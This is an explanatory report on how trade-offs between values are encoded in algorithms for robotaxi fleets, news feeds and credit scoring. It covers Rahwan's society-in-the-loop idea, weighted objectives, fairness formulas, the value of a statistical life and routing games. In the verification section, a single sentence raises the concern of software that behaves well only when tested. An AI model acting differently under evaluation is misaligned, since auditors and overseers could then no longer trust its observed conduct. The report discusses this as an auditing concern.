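# Encoding Societal Values and Their Trade-offs in Algorithms for Self-Driving Fleets, News Ranking and Credit

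## When an algorithm governs a shared outcome

A *governance algorithm* is an algorithm whose decisions distribute benefits and burdens across a large population, whoever operates it. Examples include the software that routes a fleet of driverless taxis, the program that orders posts in a social media feed, and the model that scores loan applicants. Private companies run most of these algorithms, but the decisions resemble those of a public authority because road space, attention and credit are limited, and what one person gets another often goes without. Each system trades some of one value for more of another, such as speed for safety or a lender's caution for wider access to credit. Engineers set these trade-offs when they build the system, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. Researchers working on encoding societal values study how the people affected could set them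 instead, drawing on computer science, economics, law and political philosophy.

### A road, a story and a loan

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Freeway routes suit passengers, who arrive sooner, and Waymo, which can then sell trips to the airport. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the airport business "a huge fraction of the value" within the company's reach, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). But people working on the road stood to lose. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency acted because Waymo's cars kept driving into "active construction zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment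 are present". Three had entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The order shifted the burden to passengers, whose routes, ride lengths and prices could change, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and presumably to residents of surface streets, who get the traffic that the freeway loses.

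Robotaxis also take up shared space between rides, when they have to charge and wait somewhere. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) and has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). In San Diego, a driver named José Manjarrés queued for an hour at a public charging station while Waymos used the chargers (Los Angeles Times, *‘They come in droves’*, 2026). In the Westchester district of Los Angeles, idle robotaxis took the kerb in front of Chuck Hudson's house. Waymo rerouted them after weeks of phone calls, and Hudson has since noticed them parking a few blocks away (FOX 11, *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*). Other residents seem to have lost the kerb space he regained.

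Ranking some posts lower in a news feed moves others up. In the years after 2020, Meta, the owner of Facebook, ranked news and political content lower. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracks 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 pages that carry no news, among them Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by about as much. Reactions to low-quality outlets fell especially sharply, which many readers would count as a benefit. Reactions are clicks under a post and do not show how many people saw it, so the fall in visibility is an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because the publishers were not posting less and Facebook's user base did not shrink.

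The ranking can also affect people who never open the app, for better or worse, because they live under the same laws as the users whose political views it may shift. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on X, which found that the platform's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Users whom the experimenters moved from a chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, which benefits the company, and their views on policy became somewhat more conservative.

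A loan seems more private because it directly involves only a bank and one applicant. Both gain if the applicant gets the money and repays it. Both lose if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, though probably only the applicant will feel the loss, because the bank never sees the repayments it missed. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Iyad Rahwan (2017) relays a wider concern from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* that predictions of creditworthiness may reinforce themselves and keep poor people poor. This could happen because a refused applicant goes without the car or course that would have raised their income and doesn't build a repayment record, which weakens their next application. Rahwan does not measure this effect.

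### Some terms

Anyone who gains or loses from what the algorithm does is a *stakeholder*, whether or not they use it. Manjarrés is a stakeholder in Waymo's fleet, although he was only trying to charge his own car. His lost hour is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision.

How the software treats such an hour depends on its *objective function*, the quantity that engineers set the algorithm to maximize or minimize. For a fleet, this might be the total time that passengers spend waiting and riding. Engineers can add another term, such as the time that other drivers lose, but they must give it a *weight*, the number that determines how much the term counts. If the weight is zero, Manjarrés's hour does not count. The same is true if nobody thought to add the term, so an engineer can take a position on the value of other people's time without having considered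 it.

A *constraint* is a limit that the algorithm may not cross, whatever the gain. The DMV's order works as a constraint because it bars driverless passenger rides on California freeways, however much time they would save.

Many of the values at stake are hard to measure, so engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value. A feed's software can count clicks but not the readers who came away better informed. Researchers rely on proxies too. Talaga and colleagues used reactions as a proxy for visibility and checked that proxy against data on views.

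### From one operator to a whole society

Rahwan, who was at the MIT Media Lab when he wrote the paper, starts from an older engineering idea, the *human in the loop*. A person supervises an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan gives the supervisor two functions. The first is to catch errors. For example, a loan officer may notice from an applicant's photograph that the scoring model rejected an adult as ineligible because someone entered the wrong age. The second is to answer for any harm, since a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. Robotaxis also have human supervisors, and remote staff can help a Waymo that runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, described them to Sataua as the "human components behind the scenes".

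Expert supervision of an algorithm works when people agree on the goal. Everyone aboard a plane wants it to land safely, and a loan officer can correct a date of birth without settling any question of fairness. But the officer's expertise can't determine how many defaults the bank should accept in order to lend to people with short credit histories. Applicants, shareholders and regulators want different answers, and checking the facts won't decide between them. Rahwan objects that the human-in-the-loop approach treats regulation as solved once an expert is in control. For systems with broad effects, he proposes putting *society in the loop*, which he summarizes as the human in the loop plus a social contract.

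Rahwan draws the line between the two by breadth of impact, with narrow systems on one side and broad ones on the other. That seems only roughly right, because his own examples cross the line. He treats an operator who stops an armed drone from firing on a civilian as a human in the loop, but leaves it to society to decide how much collateral damage is acceptable in autonomous warfare. Both issues can arise with the same drone. It is more useful to classify disputes than systems, by asking whether each dispute is over a mistake by an accepted standard or over the standard itself. A remote worker who guides a stranded robotaxi past traffic cones is dealing with a mistake. Hudson's quarrel over the kerb is about the standard, and nobody in a support centre has the authority to settle it.

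The social contract is an old answer to the question why anybody should obey a government. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people consent to a powerful sovereign because strangers can then deal with each other safely, knowing that a third party will enforce their agreements. Later thinkers, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau among them, tied the sovereign down: it must carry out the general will and answer for violations of basic rights. Rahwan takes from this tradition the idea that power over people needs their agreement and has to stay answerable to them. Some algorithms, he argues, are in effect sovereign over parts of social and economic life even when no government runs them. Citizens can reach a government through elections, opinion polls, civil society and the press, and they can replace the people in charge. They have few such channels to a scoring model or a feed,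 and Rahwan wants to build them. (Nobody has consented to a feed's ranking in the way that contract theory imagines, an objection that belongs with the question of who has authority.)

The phrase has since spread, and its meaning has become looser. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), society-in-the-loop covers design thinking, the redesign of organisations and mutual learning between people and machines, all under the heading of society as an active participant in AI. This broader use is legitimate, but it gives less prominence to the bargaining that was Rahwan's point.

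### What society would have to agree on

According to Rahwan, society must agree on how to resolve trade-offs between the values that a system can pursue, such as security and privacy, or rival notions of fairness. It must also agree on which stakeholders get which benefits and bear which burdens. For example, if driverless cars make the roads safer, society must decide how passengers and pedestrians will share the improvement.

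A good total can hide a bad distribution of risk, so the two are easy to confuse. Waymo's own figures, reported by Sataua, cover more than 270 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. By those figures, pedestrians share fully in the gain. Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may have been driven by versions no longer in use. Even if the figures hold, they reveal very little about road crews, a small group whose risk barely affects a fleet-wide average. The DMV intervened because of the danger to road crews, so one can accept all of Waymo's figures and still think the order justified.

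The word "society" leaves it unclear who would agree on these trade-offs. The interviewees in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of artificial intelligence, consistently assigned responsibility for such trade-offs to other people and institutions. Even Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, described his part as giving information to the groups who would make the choice. Interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is. But if the engineers and the policy people each wait for someone else to decide, the weights in the objective function will stay as the engineers first set them.

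### Three gaps

Rahwan thinks three gaps separate present practice from an algorithmic social contract. He calls the first *articulating societal values* and blames it on a cultural divide. Lawyers, ethicists and media theorists are good at showing where a system may violate a right or a principle, but they cannot always express the expectation in a form that an engineer can build to. Some expectations are easy to translate. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which gives engineers a specific task. "Keep the public well informed" and "lend fairly" are much less specific. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a more recent framework, tries to bridge this gap with institutions. Review boards and panels of affected groups would have a say in fairness thresholds and acceptable levels of risk, which developers now often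 set alone. A further step would turn legal requirements into constraints that the system enforces, and this is the hard part because somebody has to choose the number.

The next gap is *quantifying externalities and negotiating trade-offs*. Some externalities are easy to count, such as time spent in a charging queue, but others arise through a long chain of causes. To learn how X's ranking affects political attitudes, Gauthier and colleagues had to randomly assign thousands of people to have the algorithm on or off for seven weeks. Switching it on moved opinions, but switching it off did not move them back. Even after the effects are measured, people still have to negotiate the trade-offs. Rahwan asks which exchange is acceptable if a design protects pedestrians better and passengers a little worse. Regulators already answer such questions when they set a speed limit, but a speed limit is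 a single number, while a car's software contains many design choices that shift risk from one person to another. A system that learns from experience may also drift away from the balance its programmers intended.

The remaining problem is *verifying compliance*. Computer scientists cannot always describe what their systems do in terms that ethicists and lawyers could check against an agreement, and even "fairness" has several mathematical definitions. Publishing the source code would be of limited help, because discrimination and similar faults often emerge only when the code runs on data. Rahwan would judge algorithms as we judge people, by their conduct, with auditors to examine it and some precaution against software that behaves well only when tested. Waymo's freeway service shows why conduct has to be the measure. After incidents in construction zones in the spring, the company paused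 the service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and began to return to the freeways in late July. In November its cars were driving into construction zones again. Waymo's corrections had not been enough, though there is no need to suspect bad faith.

Even a verified agreement would become outdated. Rahwan observes that values and technology change together, and that smartphones were so useful that they changed people's expectations of privacy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Sample Project*, a page on society-in-the-loop research, also raises the possibility that too much regulation of adaptive systems could backfire. Rahwan's paper sets out an agenda and does not demonstrate that a society can write and enforce such a contract.

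Whether one can depends a good deal on how the systems work, so this report first covers the objective function, then fleets, news feeds and credit, where the trade-offs already exist and researchers have measured some of their effects. It then covers the agreement: how to find out what people would accept, how to combine their judgments and write down the result, who has the right to decide, and how anyone could tell whether a system does what the agreement requires.

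## How an objective function trades one value for another

Software can compare safety with speed only after somebody has turned both into numbers. Engineers pick a proxy for each value, put the proxies on comparable scales, combine them into one objective function, and have a computer search for the option that scores best. The search only applies the trade-offs set in the earlier steps.

Take an invented example. A region has to set a single speed limit for its rural roads, and its planners have three candidates.

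| Speed limit | Extra travel time (hours a year) | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 400,000 | 4 |
| Low | 1,600,000 | 3 |

The planners have already chosen to use extra hours as a proxy for everything people lose by travelling more slowly, and deaths as a proxy for safety. Both proxies are rough, because counting deaths leaves out injuries, and counting hours treats sixty drivers who each lose a minute the same as one driver who loses an hour.

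### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the two columns is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

total cost = (w₁ × hours) + (w₂ × deaths)

The planners then pick the limit with the lowest total. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on using a language model to help people choose between competing goals, traces this method to Zadeh in 1963 and says it is still widely used.

Doubling both weights doubles every total but doesn't change which option the system chooses, so only the ratio of the weights matters. The ratio w₂/w₁ is an *exchange rate*, the number of hours the system will give up to avert one death. If it is 700,000, the totals are equivalent to 3.5 million hours for the high limit, 3.2 million for the middle limit and 3.7 million for the low limit, so the system chooses the middle limit.

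Other exchange rates give the same answer. Moving from the high limit to the middle one costs 400,000 hours and averts one death, so it is worth doing if a death averted is worth more than 400,000 hours. Moving on to the low limit averts one more death for another 1,200,000 hours. Planners who choose the middle limit therefore act as if a death averted were worth between 400,000 and 1,200,000 hours, even if none of them ever thought of a number. (An auditor can run the same reasoning backwards from past decisions, which has difficulties of its own.)

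Engineers often rescale each proxy to run from 0 to 1 before weighting it, as in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026). This stops a quantity in the millions from swamping one in single digits, but it also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the speed-limit example, the time scale would span 1,600,000 hours and the safety scale would span two deaths. Equal weights would then mean 800,000 hours per death, and the middle limit would win. Adding a very low limit, with 6,400,000 extra hours and 2 deaths, would widen both scales, and equal weights would then mean about 2,130,000 hours per death. The choice would move from the middle limit to the low one, even though the weights were unchanged and the new option was far from winning. A statement like "we weight safety and speed equally" therefore means little unless the scales are known.

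In that comparison's terms, a weighted sum is also "fully compensatory", meaning that a large enough gain on one count makes up for any loss on another. In the formula, enough hours can outweigh a sixth death, or a sixtieth. People will disagree about whether this is good sense or the flaw in the method.

### An option that no weights select

On a graph with extra hours along the bottom and deaths up the side, the high limit is at the top left, the low limit is at the bottom right, and the middle limit lies below the straight line between the other two. The three limits form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which improving one measure means worsening another. A limit with 500,000 extra hours and 4.5 deaths would not be on the frontier, because the middle limit results in fewer extra hours and fewer deaths.

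If all the weights are positive, minimizing a weighted sum always picks an option on the frontier, because an option that is worse than another on one count and no better on any other must have a higher total. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates this theorem for engineers who design the shapes of structures. But the frontier may also contain options that minimizing the sum would never pick, whatever the weights.

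Suppose the planners find a fourth limit, with 1,200,000 extra hours and an average of 3.6 deaths. It has fewer deaths than the middle limit and fewer extra hours than the low one, so no option beats it on both counts. Still, no pair of weights selects it. Moving from the middle limit to the fourth adds 800,000 hours and averts 0.4 of a death, or 2,000,000 hours per death averted. Moving from the fourth to the low limit adds 400,000 hours and averts another 0.6 of a death, or about 667,000 hours per death averted. If a death is weighted the same as 2,000,000 hours or more, the second move is also worthwhile, and the low limit is selected. With any lower weight on deaths, the middle limit is better than the fourth.

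On the graph, options with equal totals lie along a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Minimizing the total means sliding this line towards the bottom left corner until it touches the last available option. The fourth limit lies above the line that joins the middle and low limits, so whatever the slope, the sliding line reaches another option after it. *ParetoChat* calls such an option *unsupported*. Weights can reach the whole frontier if it is convex, which here means that it curves towards the corner without any bumps. A frontier made up of a few separate options often isn't convex.

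The problem is worse when the whole frontier bulges away from the corner, because weights can then select only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. If the region's planners had to drop the middle limit, the weighted sum would select the high limit at any exchange rate below 800,000 hours per death and the low limit at any rate above it. No weights would select the fourth limit, the only compromise left. A small change to a weight could move the whole region from one extreme to the other.

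Whether it matters that no weights select the fourth limit depends on whether the planners can mix options. If they could put the low limit on 40% of similar roads and the middle limit on the rest, they would get the same 3.6 deaths for 880,000 hours, and the fourth limit would waste time. But if one limit has to apply everywhere, a reasonable person might still choose the fourth, for example because the low limit's 1,600,000 hours would be too many for the region. A weighted sum assumes a constant exchange rate between deaths and hours, which someone who reasons this way doesn't have. Engineers can adjust the formula with penalty terms, but then somebody has to choose more numbers.

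### Limits and priorities

The planners can use a constraint to select the fourth limit. They can minimize extra hours while allowing no more than 3.6 deaths, or minimize deaths while allowing no more than 1,200,000 extra hours. They don't have to state an exchange rate, and the public gets a standard it can read and check, such as "no more than four deaths a year", which is much easier to argue about than a weight of 700,000.

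The constraint still trades one value for another. Suppose the planners have only the original three limits and cap deaths at four, so they choose the middle limit. Tightening the cap to three would force them down to the low limit and lose 1,200,000 hours. This loss is the *shadow price* of the constraint, the amount by which the objective gets worse when the limit tightens by one unit. (Mathematicians define it for very small changes, but with only three options it changes in jumps.) A cap that the best option already meets has a shadow price of zero, so a cap of six deaths would not change the planners' choice.

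Calculating shadow prices exposes inconsistencies that constraints conceal. If a road agency gives up 1,200,000 hours to avert one death while a rail agency refuses to give up 100,000, moving some of the effort from road to rail would save more lives for the same lost time. The two agencies' caps might sound equally strict, so nobody would notice the inconsistency. A constraint also hides differences within the limit. An algorithm that minimizes hours under a cap of four deaths treats three deaths as no better than four, so it will use up whatever risk the cap allows.

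A *strict priority ordering* ranks the values and counts a lower one only when options tie on every higher one. If safety ranks first, the planners choose the low limit. If they are also offered the very low limit, they choose that despite its 6,400,000 hours, and they would then accept any delay to save a further hundredth of a death, so the exchange rate is infinite. If time ranks first, they choose the high limit, however many people die.

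The ordering makes the ranking public, and it appeals to people who believe some values cannot be compared at all. But it obscures how little the lower values count, since they matter only when the higher ones tie, and exact ties between measured quantities are rare. Designers can soften the ordering by treating small differences as ties, for instance anything under half a death a year. They then have to decide how small a difference to ignore, which again means deciding how much of one value to risk for another.

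### From values to people

The speed-limit table adds up hours and deaths over a whole population, so no rule based on it can account for whether the same few people bear most of the burden. An objective function that accounts for this has to start from how each person or group fares.

Economists write the welfare of person *i* as uᵢ and combine everyone's welfare into a total, W, which the algorithm makes as large as possible. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) sets out the main ways of doing so:

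- Sum of welfare: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Extra weight for the worse off: W = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1−α)
- Maximin: W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The sum is the utilitarian rule, under which a unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods for planning and logistics, links it to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. The formula with α, known as *alpha fairness*, ranges between these two rules. At α = 0 it is the plain sum, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. At α = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so the formula instead uses the sum of the logarithms of everyone's welfare, which ranks options the same way as the product of their welfare scores. This case is also called the Nash bargaining solution or proportional fairness,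 and telecommunications researchers adopted it for communication networks in the 1990s under the latter name.

Another invented example shows how the rules differ. A city has three plans for dividing a robotaxi fleet between its centre and its outskirts. The two districts have equal populations, and the city scores each district's welfare under each plan.

| Plan | Centre | Outskirts | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
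|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 24 | 80 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 22 | 112 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 | 9 |

The sum favours plan A, which leaves the outskirts with very little. Maximin favours plan C, which gives the outskirts one point more than plan B and the centre four points fewer. It would still favour plan C if the centre lost forty points, provided that the centre did not drop below the outskirts. Alpha fairness with α = 1 favours plan B.

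Under alpha fairness, the number α sets how much one person's gain counts relative to another's. A small gain for a person with welfare u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If one person has half the welfare of another, a small gain for the worse-off person counts twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. As α rises in the example, the highest-scoring plan changes from A to B at a little under 0.4, and from B to C at a value between 4 and 5.

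The parameter in alpha fairness controls the trade-off, but people often can't tell beforehand which value suits their case. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports this as the general criticism of alpha fairness. It is hard to see, for example, how a city council could choose between 0.4 and 4. In November 2023 the White House budget office finalized guidance on cost-benefit analysis that included a similar formula, which counted a dollar of benefit for more when it went to a poorer person. Critics doubted that the formula's assumptions reflected what society wants. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in January 2025, as Lisa Robinson of Harvard's school of public health recounts.

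Threshold rules may be easier to discuss. One version follows maximin until fairness reduces total welfare too much, then switches to maximizing that total. Another starts by maximizing total welfare and switches to maximin once inequality becomes too great. The switching point, Δ, is a gap in welfare, and *Operational Research* suggests that people may be able to interpret it in practice, unlike α. In one such model, however, the welfare of disadvantaged people other than the very worst off does not affect the result if they are within Δ of the bottom. Researchers have addressed this with a rule that gives priority to the worst off, then to the next worst off, and so on.

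A more basic difficulty is that all these rules assume a point of welfare means the same in the centre as in the outskirts, and alpha fairness also needs a meaningful zero. If the city's analysts had started their scale 20 points lower, every score would be 20 points higher, but no district would be better or worse off. The sum would still favour plan A and maximin plan C. But the products would be 960, 952 and 870, so alpha fairness with α = 1 would switch from plan B to plan A.

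### The value of a statistical life

Governments have published one exchange rate of this kind for decades. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safer road is worth its cost, it converts deaths averted into dollars using the *value of a statistical life*. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, currently sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

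The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what any particular person's life is worth. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million for a change that, on average, saves one of them, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

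Nobody sells such reductions separately, so the department infers their price from wages. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and economists estimate how much of the difference compensates for the danger, after allowing for other features of the worker and the job. In 2013, on the advice of a panel of economists, the department averaged nine such studies and got $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It excluded six other studies, two of them because their estimates of about $22 million and $36 million seemed implausibly high. Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The exclusion may have been justified, but it shows that the official figure depends on judgment as well as data. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes.

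The department also puts a dollar value on time, traditionally as a percentage of hourly income. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), its training slides for applicants to a highway and freight grant programme, values an hour of travel at $21.80 and an averted death at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. At those values, averting one death is worth about 628,000 hours. This falls between 400,000 and 1,200,000, so a federal analyst using those values would choose the middle limit in the invented speed-limit table.

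The slides apply both prices to a hypothetical railway crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. A $50 million bridge or underpass would bring yearly benefits of about $400,000 in travel time saved and $9.6 million in deaths prevented. The calculation also contains a less obvious exchange rate, a 7% annual discount rate on future benefits, which makes a death prevented in 2037 count for a little over half as much as one prevented in 2028.

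Actual decisions can imply very different rates. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied 21 states that did so and found speeds rose by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. The states saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, a fifth of what the department's current prices would require. Ashenfelter and Greenstone value those hours at $1.54 million in 1997 dollars and treat this as an upper limit on the value the states placed on a life. That assumes the legislators knew what they were trading, which is not certain.

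The main objection to the official figure is that what people will pay for safety depends on what they have. A worker with savings and other offers can refuse a dangerous job or hold out for more money, while one who needs this month's rent may take it for very little extra pay. The LPE Project's *The value of a statistical life*, an essay prompted by the pandemic, argues that a weaker bargaining position makes workers appear to value their lives less. Wage studies would then measure workers' bargaining power as well as how much they value their lives. *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?* (2020) adds that the method values risks to people of different ages and incomes in ways that lack intuitive support, and that its recommendations on social distancing differ sharply from those of rules that sum welfare or give extra weight to the worse off.

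The department answers part of this objection by using a single national value, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. A bridge in a poor county therefore gets the same credit for each death averted as one in a rich county. But this doesn't correct the wages used to calculate the average, and a dollar of cost still counts the same whether a rich or a poor household pays it.

An agency can also decline to publish a price. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules, because it thought the figures suggested more certainty than it had. It would still estimate the reductions in emissions. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* described this as valuing human life at zero dollars. The article replies that the Clean Air Act requires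 the EPA to set pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of health, so a missing price does not abolish the standards. A legal standard can indeed protect health as a constraint without a published price. But wherever officials compare totals in dollars, a benefit without a price adds nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

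## Fleet routing and travel time

Minutes measure the time that both a whole town and each driver lose in traffic, so one can calculate exactly how much a fairer routing pattern adds to the town's total travel time.

Suppose all the drivers in a town commute from the same suburb to the same office district, and there are two ways to get there. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 15 minutes with a quarter of the traffic and 60 with all of it. (The economist Arthur Pigou described a case like this in 1920.)

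If drivers choose their own routes, they all end up on the bridge, and everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. As long as anyone is still on the ring road, the bridge takes less than 60 minutes, so that person can save time by switching. The result is a *user equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route alone.

The *system optimum* is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. If a share x of the drivers use the bridge, the average trip takes 60x² + 60(1 − x) minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, so the average is 45 and nobody's trip is longer than before. But the pattern won't last on its own, because anyone on the ring road could save almost half an hour by taking the bridge.

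Drivers miss the optimum because each considers only their own delay. Suppose 500 of 1,000 drivers take the bridge. One more car delays each of them by 0.06 minutes, less than four seconds, which adds up to 30 minutes. This total is the *marginal cost* that the extra driver imposes on others. A driver who added it to their own travel time would get 60 minutes for the bridge, the same as for the ring road.

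The average travel time in equilibrium is 4/3 of the average at the optimum. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can't be higher on any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. Real roads clog more abruptly, and traffic engineers often assume that delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If crossing the bridge took 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of traffic using it, the equilibrium average would still be 60 minutes, but the optimal average would be about 28 minutes.

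### How unequal the trips may be

The town might object to half its commuters travelling twice as long as the other half. Suppose it rules that the slower trip may take at most 1.5 times as long as the faster one. The ring road always takes 60 minutes, so the bridge must take at least 40, and two thirds of the drivers must use it.

| Pattern | Share on the bridge | Bridge (minutes) | Ring road (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
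|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | All | 60 | 60 (empty) | 60 |
| System optimum | Half | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Optimum under the cap | Two thirds | 40 | 60 | 46.7 |

The cap raises average travel time by 1.7 minutes per driver. A sixth of the drivers move from the ring road to the bridge and save 20 minutes each, while the half already on the bridge lose 10 minutes each. The remaining third still take 60 minutes, and the gap between them and the original bridge drivers narrows only because those drivers are slower.

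How strict the cap is depends on how unfairness is measured. Jahn and colleagues, who began this line of research, proposed several measures. One divides the longest travel time by the shortest between the same two places, which gives 2 at the town's optimum. Another divides the longest travel time by the travel time in user equilibrium, which gives 1, meaning no unfairness, because nobody is slower than they would have been if all drivers had chosen their own routes. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure that divides the average travel time by the shortest. It gives 45/30, or 1.5, so a cap of 1.5 on this measure would allow the optimum that the town's cap rules out.

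Su and colleagues prove that capping average unfairness never results in a higher total travel time than capping the longest trip at the same number. In their tests on four road networks, including Anaheim in California and the Friedrichshain district of Berlin, the total was lower at every level of the cap but one. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the average trip can't be longer than the longest, so the same number is a looser limit when applied to the average. Su and colleagues object that one outlier can dominate the older measure, the longest trip, which is reasonable if the outlier is a single badly routed car. But if 1% of drivers always take three times as long as everyone else, average unfairness is only 1.02, and those drivers may all live in the same neighbourhood.

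Taking turns can work better than a cap. Su and colleagues describe a trip with two such pairs of roads, one after the other. If half the drivers get the slow road both times, their trips take twice as long as everyone else's. If every driver gets one slow road and one fast one, all trips take the same time, and each road carries as much traffic as before. Commuters in the two-road town could alternate by day and average 45 minutes each, less than they would at equilibrium. But somebody would have to organize the schedule, and drivers would have to stick to it on their slow days.

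### A fleet among human drivers

A fleet operator is well placed to organize one, because it picks the route for every car it runs. Navigation apps could do something similar, but Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, a team mostly from Google Research, write in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (2025) that nearly all of them route each request for the benefit of the user who sent it. An operator may prefer to reduce the average travel time across its whole fleet. Battifarano and Qian give the example of airport pick-ups in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* (2023). Any one Uber passenger would save time by meeting the driver at the kerb, but the fleet as a whole wastes less time if all the passengers are picked up in the car park.

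Suppose a fleet controls 40% of the cars in the two-road town and minimizes the total travel time of its own passengers. It sends half its cars round the ring road so that the other half get across the bridge faster. The bridge now takes 48 minutes. Human drivers all use it and save 12 minutes each, while the fleet's passengers average 54 minutes and save 6. Human drivers therefore gain more than the fleet's passengers, even though the fleet considers only its own passengers. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a larger fleet never makes total travel time worse on roads that run side by side between two places, though in some cases a fleet has no effect until it reaches a minimum size.

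The proof assumes that human drivers are in exact equilibrium, always on the fastest route. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It simulates 1,000 drivers who choose between two routes every day. The short route takes 5 minutes when empty but clogs quickly, and the long one takes 15 minutes and has more room. The drivers learn only from their own trips, and each has a fixed preference for one of the routes. After 200 days, some of the cars become connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs) controlled by a central operator. The operator can predict exactly how many humans will use each route before it sends out its own cars, and it pursues one of five goals.

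| The fleet's goal | Effect on human drivers |
|---|---|
| Selfish: minimize the fleet's own travel time | They lose if the fleet is small and gain if it is large |
| Social: minimize everyone's travel time | They gain, at the fleet's expense unless it is very large |
| Altruistic: minimize the humans' travel time | They gain, at a heavy cost to a large fleet |
| Malicious: maximize the humans' travel time | They lose, and a large fleet can slow everyone, itself included |
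| Disruptive: maximize the humans' travel time while limiting the fleet's own | Much the same as malicious |

The selfish goal matters most, because a company might adopt it without wishing anyone harm. It makes human drivers worse off when the fleet is less than about a quarter of the traffic. Human drivers' personal preferences leave the short route a little faster than the long one, so a small fleet sends all its cars that way and slows the people already using it. In a larger fleet, the cars would get in each other's way, so the operator spreads them out. This moves traffic closer to the optimum, and human drivers gain more than the fleet does. The 25% threshold applies to the simulation's default settings. In light traffic, human drivers lose more as the fleet grows, and in very heavy traffic the fleet can gain almost nothing.

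As in the two-road town, the most efficient pattern was less equal, because the short route is fast only if enough drivers take the long one. By the simulation's delay formula, an exact equilibrium would put about 755 drivers on the short route, and both routes would take 16.4 minutes. The optimum puts about 600 drivers on the short route. Their trips take 12.2 minutes, the other 400 drivers' trips take 18.8, and the average falls to 14.8.

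A small fleet can also do harm on real road networks because trips between different places share the same streets. Battifarano and Qian construct a case in which a fleet that minimizes its own travel time raises total travel time above its level at user equilibrium, even though the human drivers choose their routes perfectly. They also calculate that a selfish fleet must make up at least 33% of vehicles on a standard test network of Sioux Falls, and 83% in Pittsburgh, to bring the whole network to the optimum without a subsidy. A city therefore can't rely on a threshold calculated for another city.

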